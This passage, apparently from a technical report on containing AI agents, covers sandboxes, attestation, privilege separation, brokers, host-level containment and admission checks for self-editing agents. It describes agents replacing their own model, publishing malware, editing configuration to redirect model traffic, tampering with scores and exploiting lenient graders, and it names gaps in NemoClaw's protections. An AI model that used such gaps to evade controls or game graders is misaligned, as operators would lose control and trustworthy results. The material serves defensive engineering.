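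3. Another computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a key that stays inside the chip.
4. The other computer checks the signature and compares the register's value with the one it expects from an approved image.

Changing a component, or the order in which the components start, changes the final value. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. In the date example, the company's payment service could refuse to give B its credentials unless B's machine had started from the approved image.

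Attestation covers only what the components measured. If they stopped at the operating system, the chip would hold no evidence about a library in a shared folder. The operating system can also measure files as programs open them, but the computer checking the attestation then needs an expected hash for each file. Even a correct attestation shows only what software the machine loaded, and an attacker may have exploited a bug in that software since then.

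### NVIDIA's NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw combines several of these arrangements. It runs OpenClaw, the program behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, inside a sandbox called OpenShell. The system's programs, libraries and settings are read-only, according to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026). The agent can write to its home folder, `/sandbox`, and to a temporary folder.

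According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening*, the read-only directories prevent an agent from replacing a system program with a harmful version or changing which servers the machine trusts. NVIDIA also removes compilers and similar build tools from the image. To change the image permanently, a developer has to edit NemoClaw's source and rebuild the sandbox.

NemoClaw fixes some limits when it creates the sandbox and leaves others adjustable. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* divides them like this:

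| Limit | Can the operator change it while the sandbox runs? |
|---|---|
| Which paths the agent can read and write | No, only by creating a new sandbox |
| What processes may do | No, only by creating a new sandbox |
| Who can connect to the gateway that controls the sandbox | No, set during the image build or first set-up |
| Which network addresses the agent can reach | Yes |
| Which model the agent uses | Yes |

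According to NVIDIA, neither the agent nor the user can change the file policy of a running sandbox. An operator can still approve individual requests for new network addresses. These approvals accumulate and last through restarts until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one.

The file policy is fixed, so NVIDIA can correctly call it locked, but it lets the agent edit part of its own runtime by default. The folder `/sandbox/.openclaw`, which holds the agent's configuration, plugins and workspace, is writable, and *Sandbox Image Hardening* calls this default intentional. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, from a preview build of the documentation, describes the risk that an agent could change its configuration so that its model requests go to an attacker's server.

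NVIDIA considers this default suitable for development but recommends locking the settings of always-on assistants that handle sensitive work. The lock gives ownership of the configuration, plugins, skills, hooks and memory to the administrator's account (root) and removes the agent's permission to write to them. It also replaces each protected file with a fresh copy, so a program that opened the old file for writing before the lock can alter only the discarded copy. The folder for session records stays writable so that the agent can save its conversations.

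NemoClaw's image includes a hash of the main settings file. By default, the agent's account owns both the hash and the settings, so the agent could change both, and NemoClaw does not rely on the hash at start-up. Once root owns the hash and the agent can't edit it, NemoClaw refuses to start if the settings don't match. The lock can also store hashes outside the sandbox, where the operator can use them to detect later changes. Sandboxes locked before NVIDIA added this feature don't have these hashes, and locking a file now can't prove that nobody altered it earlier.

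NemoClaw protects its own settings more strictly than the agent's. Landlock would allow the agent to write in NemoClaw's folder, but root owns the folder and the blueprints that define the baseline policy, so ordinary file permissions block the write.

NemoClaw also uses hashes to enforce its network limits. A rule can allow only certain programs to reach an address, for example only Git to reach GitHub. OpenShell hashes a program the first time it uses the network, and denies the request if a different program later appears under the same name. This works well for a program that is a single file, but less well for Python, because the hash covers the interpreter and not the scripts and libraries it loads. An edit to the date library would leave the interpreter's hash unchanged. Because OpenShell takes the hash on first use, it would also accept a program that someone had replaced before then.

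New code can enter the sandbox even though the system directories are read-only. NVIDIA offers ready-made network rules for common services, and the rules for PyPI let the agent install any Python package. They block publishing, so an agent can't upload a malicious package through that route, but NVIDIA warns that the packages an agent installs may contain malicious code.

Some protections also depend on the host. Landlock requires Linux kernel 5.13 or later, and on older kernels NemoClaw runs without it and gives no warning. If NemoClaw can't remove certain administrative privileges from the agent's processes, it gives a warning and still runs, although an operator can configure it not to start in that case. The silent fallback makes installation easier, but two installations with the same policy file can have different protection. NVIDIA advises operators to check that Landlock is available.

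All of this comes from the vendor's documentation, which is good evidence of how NemoClaw behaves by default but weak evidence of how well the limits would hold against an agent that tried to get past them.

### Changes in memory, search paths and prompts

Verifying a library's file doesn't guarantee that a program runs the code in that file. Once a Python program has loaded a library, any other code in the same process can replace one of the library's functions in memory. If a harness loaded a plugin that an agent had written, the plugin could change how the harness reads dates while the library's file and hash stayed the same. Some harnesses routinely make such changes when they reload their own parts while running, so an operator can't treat every change as an attack.

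The main defence is to run agent-written code in a separate process that cannot alter the harness's memory. *Sandbox Image Hardening* notes that NemoClaw removes the privilege that lets one process inspect and control others. Restarting the harness also helps, because the new process reloads its code from the verified files. A change in memory would last no longer than one batch of invoices in B, but could last for days in C.

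Keeping a library in a read-only folder doesn't help if the program finds another file of the same name first. Python searches a list of folders in order and loads the first file with the right name. Environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, can add folders to that list.

In the date example, this mechanism could legitimately give A its private copy of the library. It becomes a problem if A can also influence the variables or folders that B uses. A protected launcher can prevent this by setting B's variables itself and giving an exact location for each program. Python's isolated mode ignores Python's start-up variables and leaves the script's folder out of the search. Developers often rely on those variables and that folder, so some programs need changes before they can run in this mode. NemoClaw prevents similar interference by locking the start-up files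 that the agent's command shell reads.

Memory and prompts are harder to make read-only because they are supposed to change. An instruction in a stored note can lead an agent to skip a test or trust a certain server without any change to its code. An operator could verify instructions written by people, such as a team's rules for its agents, because these rarely change. The same check would reject every new note the agent writes. NemoClaw's lock stops the agent from altering its memory and skills at all, which also prevents it from learning between sessions. An operator who needs an agent that learns has to leave some of this material writable and protect it with other safeguards.

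Model weights can also be verified, because they are stored as files that normally change only when someone deploys a new version. In Irregular's experiment, the agent replaced the model rather than the application's code, so a check of the code would have passed. If the program that serves the model had compared the weights with a hash stored where the agent couldn't write, it would have refused the retrained version.

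### Security updates and frequent rebuilds

An immutable image also keeps its flaws until someone replaces it. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can install a security fix within minutes. With an immutable image, developers have to update the package list, build and test a new image, and restart the agents on it. If the image uses dm-verity, every change also produces a new root hash, which the operator has to distribute or sign.

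Installing every new release immediately also carries a risk, because an organisation could receive malware before anyone has reported it. In May 2026 a worm compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. A later wave planted backdoors in 32 packages belonging to Red Hat's cloud services.

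SC Media reports that the malicious package an Anthropic model published on PyPI was available for only about an hour. Waiting a day before accepting new packages would have avoided it. An installer that required a previously recorded hash for every package would also have blocked it, since nobody could have recorded a hash before the package existed. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, which requires people or scanners to examine new releases early. One system that installed this package was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials exposed there to get into a security vendor's infrastructure.

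A rough calculation shows how an operator can balance the two risks. Suppose the operator holds each new release for h days, rebuilds the image every T days, needs b days to build and test it, and restarts each agent every L days. If fixes appear at random times and restarts don't follow the builds, a fix reaches an agent after an average of

h + T/2 + b + L/2 days.

The following schedules are invented, with half a day for building and testing:

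| Schedule | Hold (h) | Rebuild (T) | Restart (L) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rebuilds, no hold | 0 days | 7 days | 7 days | 7.5 days |
| Daily rebuilds, ordinary release | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | 4.5 days |
| Daily rebuilds, urgent fix | 0 days | 1 day | 1 day | 1.5 days |

Daily rebuilds deliver an ordinary release sooner than weekly ones, even after a three-day hold. Restarts matter as much as new images, because a running agent stays on its old image until it restarts. To avoid losing work, an operator may prefer to let a running task finish before the restart, with a limit on how long that can take.

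Frequent rebuilds are safe only if package versions are pinned. If the package list leaves a version open, each rebuild may pick up an unreviewed release, and two images built from the same list on different days may contain different code. A separate service can propose updates to the pinned versions for an authorized person to approve.

Urgent fixes need extra care because they skip the hold. An attacker who controls a package can describe a malicious release as a security fix, so whoever grants the exception should confirm the flaw with an independent source, such as a public security advisory. If no fix is available yet, or the new image fails its tests, the operator can cut the agent's network access or turn off the affected tool until the next rebuild.

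## Separating the agent's privileges from those of its controls

Sandboxes, read-only images and hash checks all rely on something the agent can't change, such as a recorded root hash or the account that owns the settings. In general, a control that limits an agent must run with more privileges than the agent, and the agent must not be able to write to the control's code or rules.

Both the checking program and its rules need protection from the agent. A checking program that runs as administrator gives no protection if it reads its rules from a file in the project folder, because the agent can edit that file. A program with read-only rules is also weak if it runs under the agent's account, because a process can often stop or take control of another process run by the same user.

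### The reference monitor

The rule is older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those people was hostile, could run any program and would try to modify the operating system itself. He proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program with a list of permitted uses. It must meet three requirements:

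1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must check every access, without exception.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The list can be a table, called an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. In the invented date example, the matrix could look like this:

| | Sales report folder | Date library | The matrix itself |
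|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Read, write | Read | None |
| Agents B and C | None | Read | None |
| Library updater | None | Read, write | None |
| Administrator | Read, write | Read, write | Read, write |

A's row gives it only read access to the library, so its edit would fail, provided that A can't also write to the matrix. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user named O'Hara could find any way to access a certain file. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's permission for the file, whether he can change that permission, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. For an agent, the check must also cover the settings files, start-up scripts and libraries that the monitor depends on.

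The second requirement rules out unacknowledged exemptions. Anderson points out that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Hooks and local tool servers that run outside a coding agent's sandbox are exempt in this way.

Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to ask the operating system to read and write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

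Such tests can't replace a small design. Anderson writes that if testers fail to break into a system, they have shown only that its security is unknown.

Saltzer and Schroeder give eight design principles, which they describe as warnings rather than absolute rules. Several apply directly to agents. One is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions blocks legitimate work, so someone soon complains, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. They also recommend treating remembered decisions with suspicion, because the user's authority may have changed in the meantime. A coding agent's "don't ask again" option creates such a remembered decision.

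### OpenSSH's monitor and its unprivileged child

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, shows how developers can apply these ideas to existing software. Its server needs administrator rights throughout a connection, for example to use the private key that proves the server's identity. In older versions, the code that read data from strangers on the internet also had these rights, so a bug in that code could give an attacker control of the machine.

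Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes. A privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child for each connection. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and sees only an empty folder. It handles the network traffic and asks the monitor for anything that needs special rights:

1. The child asks for the numbers it needs to set up encryption. The monitor reads them from a file and returns them.
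2. The child sends a hash of the values exchanged so far and asks for a signature. The monitor signs it and returns the signature, but never the private key.
3. The child sends the name of the person logging in. The monitor reports whether that person may log in.
4. The child sends the password. The monitor checks it and reports the result.
5. After a successful login, the monitor replaces the child with a new process that has that user's rights and no others.

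The monitor tracks the current stage and accepts only requests that belong to it. The child can make each of the first two requests only once before login. If the child makes a request that the current stage does not allow, the monitor shuts down.

About two thirds of the code no longer needed special rights:

| | Lines without special rights | Lines with special rights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH's own code | 10,360 | 3,403 |
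| Code from other projects | 7,229 | 4,988 |
| Total | 17,589 (67.7%) | 8,391 (32.3%) |

Provos and his co-authors estimate from this that two thirds of programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra rights. The estimate assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, which is unlikely. It may be too low for the errors that matter most, because the child process now runs much of the code that strangers can reach directly.

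Better evidence comes from five past flaws that let attackers become administrator. Provos and his co-authors found that OpenSSH's privilege separation would have contained all five. The developers did not know about some of these flaws when they designed the separation. One was in a compression library from another project, so a review of OpenSSH's own source would not have found it.

Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH required changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

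An attacker who takes over the child can still waste the machine's resources, open network connections or send malformed requests to look for a bug in the monitor. After login, the child also has all of the user's rights. A coding agent usually starts with this kind of access to its user's files and accounts, so copying OpenSSH's division would protect the administrator but not the user from the agent. For agents, the division must also withhold some of the user's powers.

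### One brokered action

A broker is a program that holds a privilege and uses it on request. It can apply rules that a sandbox can't, because a sandbox has little information about the purpose of an action. Provos and his co-authors note that a sandbox around the OpenSSH server can't detect whether a user has logged in. Similarly, a network rule can allow or block connections to a mail server, but it can't check whether a payment reminder is due.

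Suppose that in the date example agent C no longer has the password for the company's email account. A broker running under another account holds it. C sends a reminder as follows:

1. C sends the broker a short request to remind the customer about invoice 1047. The request has no field for an email address, an amount or any text.
2. The broker asks the operating system which account sent the request. It does not rely on a name in the message, which any process could write.
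3. The broker checks the format and rejects a request with missing or additional fields.
4. It compares the request with its policy. C may send reminders only for unpaid invoices that are past their due date, at most once a week for each invoice and 50 times a day in total.
5. The broker looks up the customer's address, fills in a fixed letter and sends it with the company's password.
6. It tells C that the reminder has gone out, or which rule prevented it.

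The password never enters C's process or the model's prompt, so C can't reveal it, whatever instructions it receives. The division also makes it easier to say what an attacker would gain from each part:

| Part | What it holds | What is lost if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent C | A list of invoices and a channel to the broker | Confidentiality of the list; up to 50 badly chosen reminders a day, all for overdue invoices |
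| Broker | The email password, customers' addresses and read access to the policy | Control over what the company sends, until someone changes the password |
| Administrator's account | Write access to the policy and the broker's code | Every limit on C, and everything the broker holds |
| Host's operating system | The memory and files of all the processes | Everything above |

The broker is useful only if it limits what C can request. If it accepted any text and any address, C could email anyone in the company's name without knowing the password. If it ran any command with the company's credentials, C would regain almost all the privileges that the separation had removed. Developers therefore have to design a separate request for each kind of action, which is practical for reminders but harder for open-ended work such as programming.

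An alternative that takes less work is to give the agent a credential with few permissions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, includes limits on credentials among the basic controls on an agent's tools. The agent can still leak such a credential, but anyone who obtains it can do only what it permits. A sandbox's network rules do not provide this limit. According to the documentation for Kilo Code, a coding agent for VS Code and the command line, if a user allows connections to GitHub, the agent can do anything there that the active token permits, in any repository the token covers.

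### The confused deputy

A broker can also misuse its authority without an attacker controlling it. This can happen when the broker acts as a confused deputy, a privileged program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it because it fails to check whose authority should apply.

Suppose the company makes the date library read-only for all three agents and creates an updater that may write to it. Agents can ask the updater to install a new version. On Wednesday, A sends its day-first version with a note that the sales report's test now passes. The updater confirms that the request is well formed and that its own permissions allow it to write to the library's folder, then installs the file. That evening, B prints the same wrong due dates as before.

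The updater mistakenly checked only whether it could change the library, not whether A was entitled to change code that B and C load. A never wrote to the library, and no program exceeded its permissions.

The updater could instead base its decision on the requester's authority. A's row in the access matrix allows it to change only the sales report's folder, so the updater would install the new version there as a private copy and leave the shared one unchanged. This requires every request to carry a reliable record of who made it. If A can ask B to forward the request, the record must still show that the request came from A.

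Another remedy is to make the requester supply the permission with the request. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. On Unix systems, an open file can serve as one, because a process can pass it to another process. OpenSSH's monitor uses this method to give a logged-in user's process a terminal that the process couldn't open itself. In the date example, A would open the target file for writing and pass it to the updater, which would write only to that file. A can't open the shared library for writing, so it couldn't have the updater overwrite the library.

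Neither remedy helps if the deputy runs code that the requester can change. In the original version of the example, every agent can write to the shared library. Suppose the email broker uses that library to work out when an invoice is due. On Saturday 11 April, C asks for a reminder about the order dated 04/03/2026. A broker with its own protected copy of the library reads the date as 3 April, calculates a due date of 3 May and refuses. A broker that imports the shared copy reads 4 March, calculates 3 April and sends the reminder. C's request and the written policy are the same in both cases, but A's repair to a sales report has changed how the broker applies the policy. A broker should therefore load its libraries from a place where no agent can write.

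### Controls in the host

Separate accounts are enough only while the agent lacks administrator rights. An agent with those rights can read the broker's memory, change file ownership and turn off a firewall on the same machine. Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* had such rights, so a reliable control on them would have had to run outside their virtual machines.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm driven by a language model and tested it on a contained network of 33 virtual machines. The worm was meant to become administrator on the machines and copy itself to them. Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers had assumed from the start that the agent could disable any firewall, monitor or off switch inside its virtual machine, so they enforced containment from the host that ran the virtual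 machines.

Their containment had four layers:

| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Firewall | Forwarded only listed kinds of traffic, whatever network settings the agent chose inside its machine |
| Web proxy | Answered web requests from copies saved before the experiment |
| Internet isolation | Blocked outgoing connections from the servers too, in case another layer failed |
| Launch permits | Required each new copy of the agent to get permission before it ran |

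The launch permits were a partial exception to the rule. Two of the three checks ran in the agent's own code, where the agent could remove them, but containment did not depend on those two. The third ran on the host and checked the network address that the host's kernel reported for the request. Guan and colleagues explain that the permits were meant to prevent someone from accidentally starting the worm on an ordinary laptop and were not a security boundary.

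The host also protected the controls from the researchers' own mistakes. A checking program continuously tested the containment rules, and the permit service refused new launches if any rule was missing. Another program checked every 60 seconds for one important routing rule and restored it if it was missing. The agent could reach its language model only through a proxy that passed on requests and returned text but could not access files or run commands.

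Guan and colleagues report that the experiments proceeded safely. This is good evidence that the arrangement can contain an agent with administrator's rights inside its own virtual machine. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the boundary itself, because the agent's demonstrated skills were in attacking applications and operating systems, not the software that runs virtual machines. The researchers also ran the virtual machines with a larger program than cloud providers typically use, because they needed Windows machines, direct access to graphics processors and read-only storage for the first agent's source code. After the experiments, they found a minor gap in one firewall rule and recommended a stricter version.

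### Removing a tool or checking its use

A developer can restrict an agent by having its harness either leave a tool out of the list it gives the model or check each call to that tool.

Bui argues for removing tools, based on experience with OpenDev. An early version switched the main agent into a planning mode in which it was not supposed to change files. The agent sometimes failed to leave this mode and stayed unable to write until a person intervened. OpenDev now gives planning to a separate helper agent that has only read-only tools. According to Bui, the lack of a writing tool, rather than a check, prevents the helper from writing. The main agent never changes mode, so it can't get stuck in planning mode.

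Removing tools from the model's list keeps it from wasting calls on requests that the harness will refuse, and leaves no approval prompt for a user to accept by mistake. But the list is only text in the prompt, and a model can still produce the name of a tool that isn't on it, so something must reject that call. OpenDev's tool registry, which carries out calls, also blocks write operations in planning mode. The helper does still save its finished plan to a file.

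A general shell weakens the case for removal much more. An agent with a shell can create, change and delete files, install software and start other programs, so taking away its editing tool is inconvenient but barely limits what it can do. The agent can also use the shell to bypass checks on individual tools, as happened in many of the reports of file misuse. In OpenDev, one tool cannot overwrite an existing file and another cannot edit a file that someone else has modified since the agent last read it, but a shell command can get around both rules. Kilo similarly warns that denying the reading tool access to a file does not stop a search tool or a shell command from displaying the file's contents.

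Removing a tool limits an agent only if none of its remaining tools can do the same thing. A planner with only reading and searching tools can meet this condition. A programming agent that must run tests usually can't, because it can write a test that does whatever the missing tool did, so the operating system or a broker has to enforce its limits.

OpenDev also has a policy system, separate from the model, that checks calls. Users choose whether to approve every call, only those that may change something, or none. More specific rules can match an exact command, its opening words or a text pattern. OpenDev tries the rules in order of priority, and the first match determines whether it runs the command, refuses it, asks the user or requires the user to edit it first. Rules against especially destructive commands have high priority, and neither a user's settings nor the automatic mode can override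 them. An organisation can also add hooks that receive each proposed call and can block or rewrite it, for example by turning a command into a trial run that changes nothing.

An injected instruction can't persuade its way past such rules, since no model makes the decision. However, the rules for shell commands have the same weakness as other filters that check a command's text rather than its effect. The rules are also only as safe as the files that hold them. OpenDev stores one set in the user's home folder and another in the project folder, where a coding agent normally works. None of the five safety layers that Bui lists is an operating-system limit on writing to those files. Without such a limit, the agent may be able to edit the policy even though it is stored outside the model.

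Bui presents these rules as lessons from engineering, so they show how a policy system can work but not how much harm it prevents. Measuring that requires comparing the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without the policy. Either figure alone can mislead, because a policy that refused every call would stop every attack but also every task.

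### Settings that a project can only tighten

Anyone who can change a project's repository, including an agent, can change the settings a team shares through it. If a project's settings could turn off the sandbox, a user could lose its protection just by opening a stranger's project.

Kilo handles this by making the effect of project settings one-sided. A project can turn the sandbox on or deny network access. It can't turn off a sandbox that the user's global settings require, allow a network connection that they deny, or add writable folders. If U is the set of actions that the user's settings allow and P is the set that the project's settings allow, the agent gets

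E = U ∩ P

E can never contain an action outside U, whatever someone writes in the project's file. The user therefore doesn't have to read that file to know the limits.

OpenDev combines its approval rules differently. When the user and the project have rules for the same pattern, the project's rule takes priority. Bui's example is a shared project that restricts Docker commands which a user would normally allow. But the same priority also works in the other direction:

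| User's rule | Project's rule | If a project can only tighten | If the project takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Deny | Allow | Deny | Allow |

In the last row, a project relaxes a limit that the user set deliberately. OpenDev's protected rules against destructive commands still apply, but the user's other restrictions may not.

Kilo applies the same principle to helper agents. A helper can write only to the extra folders that its own settings list and that the main agent may also write to. Otherwise, an agent could get around its limits by starting a helper with wider permissions. Kilo also makes its global settings read-only to sandboxed commands, so that an agent can't enlarge U for a later session.

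These rules do not restrict the user. Kilo's sandbox is off by default, and a user's saved choice for a project takes precedence over the configured default. A team's project file therefore can't keep the sandbox on for a colleague who has switched it off for that project.

Tighten-only settings are also inconvenient when a project legitimately needs more access. If one project's tests must reach a server, only the user's global settings can allow it, and the exception then applies to the user's other projects. A project can opt out by denying network access, but that cancels all the user's exceptions, including any the project needs. A finer rule would let the user attach an exception to a single project and store it outside that project's folder.

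## Checking changes before they take effect

Limits that a project can tighten but not loosen suit an operator who wants the agent to leave its runtime alone. An operator who wants the agent to improve its own tools has to allow some changes, and so needs an admission check, a test outside the agent's control that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. The agent can then edit its own copy of the tools freely, because the edited copy doesn't run unless it passes.

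In the invented date example, the only check on agent A's edit was the sales report's test, which A ran itself. Other checks would have judged the same edit as follows:

| Check | Verdict on A's edit |
|---|---|
| The edited library loads without an error | Accept |
| The sales report's test passes | Accept |
| The edit grants no new permissions | Accept |
| Sample invoices keep their correct due dates | Refuse |

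### Exo's guardian

Krentsel and colleagues built Exo to check changes before they take effect. Its protected layer stores the history, credentials and saved files, and controls the sandbox. A much smaller editable policy determines what goes into the prompt, which tools the model gets and how the agent tries to improve itself.

Exo's state s_t, as described earlier, includes durable data d_t and the harness now in force, π_t. The protected mechanism K, which applies each action the agent chooses, must obey two rules. The first concerns the history H, which records messages, tool calls, their results and every replacement of the harness:

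H(d_t) ≼ H(d_{t+1})

The symbol ≼ means that the earlier history is the unchanged beginning of the later one. K can add records but never alter or delete them. Memory and task files may change, but K keeps their earlier versions.

The second rule covers replacing the current harness π_t with a candidate π′. A program called the guardian, G, returns 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to refuse it:

π_{t+1} = π′ if G(s_t, π′) = 1, and π_t otherwise

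A replacement takes five steps:

1. The agent edits a copy of its harness in the sandbox.
2. The agent asks for the new version to take over.
3. The guardian, which runs independently of the harness, builds the candidate and tests it.
4. If the candidate passes, it continues the same task with the history and sandbox intact. If it fails, the old harness carries on.
5. Exo adds the request and its outcome to the history.

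Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that the history survives any number of replacements. The starting state satisfies the first rule, and every operation that K permits preserves it, so the rule holds after any finite sequence of operations, however badly the agent edits its code. By the same argument, if the guardian G accepts only candidates with some property C, every harness that Exo installs has C when it is installed.

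The value of this second guarantee depends entirely on C. Exo's default guardian checks only that the candidate builds, and a harness that deletes a user's files or misreads every date can still build without errors. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stricter guardians, which they leave to future work, that would have a model inspect the code, try the candidate in a copy of the environment, or show the evidence to a person for approval. The agent could propose extra tests, but someone else would have to authorise any change to the acceptance criteria.

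Exo can also roll back code, data and sandbox separately. If an agent installs a faulty search tool, saves a useful fact about a customer and then damages a project file, an operator can restore the earlier harness and a snapshot of the sandbox without losing the fact. The failed attempt stays in the history, so the agent can look it up before trying the same thing again. Rollback cannot undo effects outside the system, such as an email the agent has already sent.

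### What Exo saved, and where its guarantees stop

Krentsel and colleagues ran their own tests of whether self-editing makes an agent cheaper to run. Some tests compared Exo with the coding agents Codex and Pi on long objectives in an online role-playing game. Others compared Exo with a control that had the same starting policy but couldn't edit itself.

| Work | Exo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Game: train all combat skills | $3.71 | Codex $7.26, Pi $7.95 |
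| Game: the same objective on a new account | $1.92 | Codex $6.87, Pi $10.89 |
| Game: craft a difficult item | $2.99 | Codex $3.90, Pi $3.41 |
| Game: complete quests, per quest point | $0.28 | Codex $0.24, Pi $0.21 |
| AppWorld: requests across everyday apps, per task | $0.141 | Control $0.359 |
| SREGym: faults in running services, per incident | $0.584 | Control $0.892 |
| Continual Learning Bench: coding issues, per issue | $0.436 | Control $0.507 |

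The comparisons with the control are better evidence because the two agents differed only in whether they could edit their policy. On AppWorld, both passed 96.9% of the held-out tasks. Exo cost an average of $32.70, including the cost of learning, compared with $57.36 for the control.

The combat and crafting figures come from a single run each. Exo spent more at first, while it wrote tools for repetitive work, and recovered the cost later. Quests involved little repetition, so it did not recover the cost there. A weaker model, gpt-5-mini, made few edits on AppWorld and did not reuse the tools it had written. Its costs and pass rate were close to the control's.

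These experiments measured cost and task success, not whether the guardian stops harmful edits. In the first combat run, the agent edited itself sixteen times, and the default guardian would have accepted any version that built successfully.

An appendix to the paper gives conditions for the guarantees. The agent must have no direct access to the protected storage. Exo's development configuration, which leaves much more writable, does not enforce this. If a new harness hangs, something independent must have the authority to stop it and start a fallback. Snapshots can also be incomplete. Docker snapshots omit the memory of running processes and any source files that the sandbox uses from the host.

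### The Infinity Machine's gate

The research agent in *Infinity Machine* has to pass a stricter check. Its editable layer, the genome, contains prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs and the procedure for proposing edits. The protected layer, the kernel, contains the graders, hidden test data, version archive, spending limits and the gate itself. An edit to the genome goes through these steps:

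1. A meta agent reads the records of recent runs and proposes one edit. It states the evidence, the cause of the problem and the tasks that the edit should fix.
2. Before any grading, the kernel confirms that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and that every kernel file is identical to the original.
3. The kernel runs the candidate on development tasks and on held-out tasks.
4. It refuses the candidate if either score falls by more than 0.03, a margin for noise, or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times that of the current version.
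5. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.

The last step treats a large gain as a warning. A small edit can produce a large, real improvement, but the gain can also come from exploiting a fault in the grader. A person can tell which by reading the edit.

The limits in step 4 are relative to the current version, so small losses can accumulate. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* gives the general bound. If each later edit may worsen performance on earlier tasks by up to ε, the total loss can reach the sum of all the ε values. Ten accepted edits that each lose 0.03 would lower the score by 0.30, and five that each raise the cost by half would make it 7.6 times as high. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed starting version would prevent this drift.

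So far the gate has judged only one edit that the system derived for itself. The edit added four pieces of advice to the playbook, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had already tried. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on development tasks and stayed at 1.000 on held-out tasks, but the gate refused the edit because the cost was 2.02 times as high. The trial shows that the cost limit works, but the held-out tasks could reveal only harm, not improvement, because their score was already at its maximum. The original genome produced all the discoveries in the paper, though the operator's own changes to the harness were decisive for several of them.

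### Why the grader stays outside the editable layer

An improvement loop keeps the versions with the highest scores. If the agent can edit the program that computes the scores, the highest-scoring edit may be one that makes the program give everything full marks. The loop would keep that version and build on it even if the edit was an accident.

A harmful edit can be easy to miss. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) give the example of a large and mostly harmless change in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. They had an AI model audit published runs of several self-improving systems. The model flagged at least one integrity problem in 63.1% of iterations for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% for hyperagents.

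These rates cover altered scores, missing results, wrong records and actions beyond an agent's permissions, so a flagged edit may not have affected which version won. In tests with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. An iteration can contain many edits, so the chance of a false alarm in an iteration may be higher than 6.3%.

An agent can still check its own work even if it cannot change the grader. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* lets candidates revise their internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records that determine it.

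The grader also has to run separately from the code it grades, because code in the same process could alter the grader in memory. The Infinity Machine's kernel therefore grades each solution in a fresh sandbox. The kernel also keeps its own record of the agent's tool calls, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. For tasks with hidden data, the agents see only a public score, and the result that counts comes from data no agent can read.

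A grader can be wrong even when it is fully protected. In one task, the Infinity Machine's agents had to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. In two and a half minutes, an agent appeared to cut the network to one parameter by rewriting four others as ordinary constants, which the grader did not count. In a search for planets in telescope data, another task, an agent noticed that there was no cap on credit for isolated dips in brightness and submitted 240 of them.

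The agents exploited lenient graders four times. In two cases, they had described the weakness in their notes or final message before the operator found it in the scores, so reading what agents write is an easy additional check. In eight of the 39 runs that beat their starting solution, the gain came wholly or partly from a grader flaw that the operator later fixed, so any version that a flawed grader accepted needs to be retested after the fix.

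### Checking a grader that an agent wrote

The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses the research problem and writes the grader for it. Outside this mode, a person must approve an agent-written grader before the system uses it. Autonomous mode replaces that approval with three checks:

1. The kernel runs the grader on at least four cases with known outcomes. Valid solutions must get the stated values, and invalid ones must fail or score no better than the starting solution.
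2. A second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the grader accepts. The kernel runs every attempt through the grader and refuses the grader if one succeeds.
3. After the search, a third agent receives the problem and the best solution but never sees the grader. It writes its own checker, and the kernel compares the two results.

The first two checks determine whether the search can begin, and the third applies to its result. In the first of three autonomous runs, the second agent found that the record the system was trying to beat was out of date, and the kernel rejected the task. Without this check, the system might have reported an old result as a discovery.

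In a later run, the agent-written score ranked worse solutions above better ones, and all three checks missed it. They tested whether the grader accepted the right solutions but not whether it ranked them in the right order. Scoring two valid solutions, one known to be better, would have exposed the fault, and the author plans to add a test of the score's direction. Any admission check that tests only for passes and failures can miss the same fault, which matters when the score is later used to choose between versions.

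### Limits on cost and permissions

Shah and Kathrotia write the aim of a self-improving harness as a constrained objective:

choose h to maximise E[R(τ)]

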